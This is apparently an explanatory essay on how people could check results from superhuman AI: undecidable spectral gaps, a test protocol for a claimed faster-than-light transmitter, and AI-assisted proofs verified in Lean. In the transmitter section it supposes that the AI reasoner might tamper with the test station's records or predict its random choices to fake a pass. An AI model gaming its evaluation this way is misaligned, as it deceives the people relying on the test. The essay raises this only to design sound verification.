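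Given enough time, a computer could answer any question in PSPACE, but no algorithm can solve the spectral gap problem in every case. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf showed this by designing imaginary materials whose particles interact so that the lowest-energy state records each step of a computation. Whether such a material has a gap above its lowest energy depends on whether the computer's program ever stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can always answer that question.

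The result also limits what anyone could prove about individual materials. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, there is a material for which the axioms imply neither that it has a gap nor that it doesn't. A superhuman AI could not give people a proof from those axioms to check, because none exists. It could add an axiom that settles the question, but people would then have to decide whether to believe the axiom.

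An experiment would not settle it either, because the theorem is about infinite materials. In some of these examples, a sample can behave as if it had no gap until it reaches an enormous size, then suddenly show one. These materials are highly artificial, though, and physicists routinely measure the gaps of ordinary semiconductors.

### Testing a claim about nature

A proof about the equations of physics may be correct and still not describe the real world. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a fluid obeying the equations would sometimes reach infinite speed, which, as Scientific American notes, cannot happen in nature. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so physicists expect the equations to become inaccurate before the speed becomes infinite.

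People can easily check a claim about nature if it leads to a prediction that contradicts rival theories and that existing instruments can test. Science 2.0 calls for researchers to publish specific numerical predictions, with uncertainties, before anyone has the data, so that the answer cannot have been in the AI's training data. The article also casts doubt on tests that are possible only in principle, such as one that needs an accelerator as big around as the Earth's orbit.

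A working device is even better, because people can test what it does without understanding the theory behind it. Suppose a superhuman AI designed a transmitter and claimed it could signal faster than light. Engineers could build two stations 3,000 kilometres apart, a distance that light takes 10 milliseconds to cross. At the first station, a random generator would choose 0 or 1 and the transmitter would send the choice. The second station would have to record it within 5 milliseconds. After 100 rounds, the chance of guessing every choice correctly would be about one in 10³⁰.

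A timing fault like the one that misled the OPERA team could not produce a pass on this test, because the transmitter would have to beat light by 5 milliseconds, more than 80,000 times the lead that OPERA's neutrinos seemed to have. Entangled particles could not pass either. Measurements on them can agree at both stations, but neither station can choose the outcome, so the second station's results would match the generator only half the time.

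Fraud would be a more serious worry than luck. The reasoner might predict the generator's choices or tamper with the second station's records, so the testers would have to build both themselves and keep the reasoner away from them. Suppose a physicist initially puts the probability that such signals are possible at one in a billion, and there is one chance in 10,000 that a trick or a fault would produce a perfect score. One success would raise the physicist's probability to about one in 100,000, a second to 9 percent and a third to 99.9 percent, as long as different teams ran the tests and could not share the same flaw. Three successes would therefore overturn the verdict that such signals are impossible, even if the results still fit several theories of how the device worked.

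If the reasoner said instead that faster-than-light signals are impossible, it could not build a device to demonstrate this. It could give a formal proof that such signals contradict relativity, and people could check the proof with Lean. But the proof would give no new evidence about whether relativity is true.

### Results that nobody understands

Alpöge does not yet understand all of his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He worked with Claude for about six weeks and says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. Mathematicians disagree about how much a result like this is worth.

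Those who count the Riemann proof as established can point out that people have always relied on proofs they haven't checked. No researcher can personally verify every result they use, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a way to address this problem. Sutherland, who ran some of the checks, put the chance that something is wrong with the proof at "approximately zero". That is far more confident than the referees for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, who were 99 percent certain after four years.

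Others think that a proof fails its purpose if nobody understands it. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, highlights Tao's phrase "proof indigestion", which describes having more true results than people can absorb. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider awarding its prize for the Riemann hypothesis until a proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

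People can miss an important result inside a longer proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a major result in an intermediate step of the matrix multiplication paper. The step shows that any circuit that checks a list for repeats must grow faster than the list, a kind of bound that researchers had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed its importance.

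A theorem is less useful when people don't understand it, but it is no less likely to be true. People who only want to know whether a faster method of multiplying matrices exists can rely on the checked proof now. Explanations may follow, and AI can help write them. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into a readable account.

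Physicists have a special reason to want such explanations, because they get around no-go theorems by finding assumptions that fail. A proof checker would help them find the assumptions even before they understood the proof. Coleman and Mandula took it for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, but to state their theorem in Lean they would have had to write that assumption down. Physicists could also delete an assumption from a 17-million-line proof and see which steps Lean rejected. They would still need some knowledge of physics to judge whether the assumption might fail in nature, and an experiment to find out whether it does.
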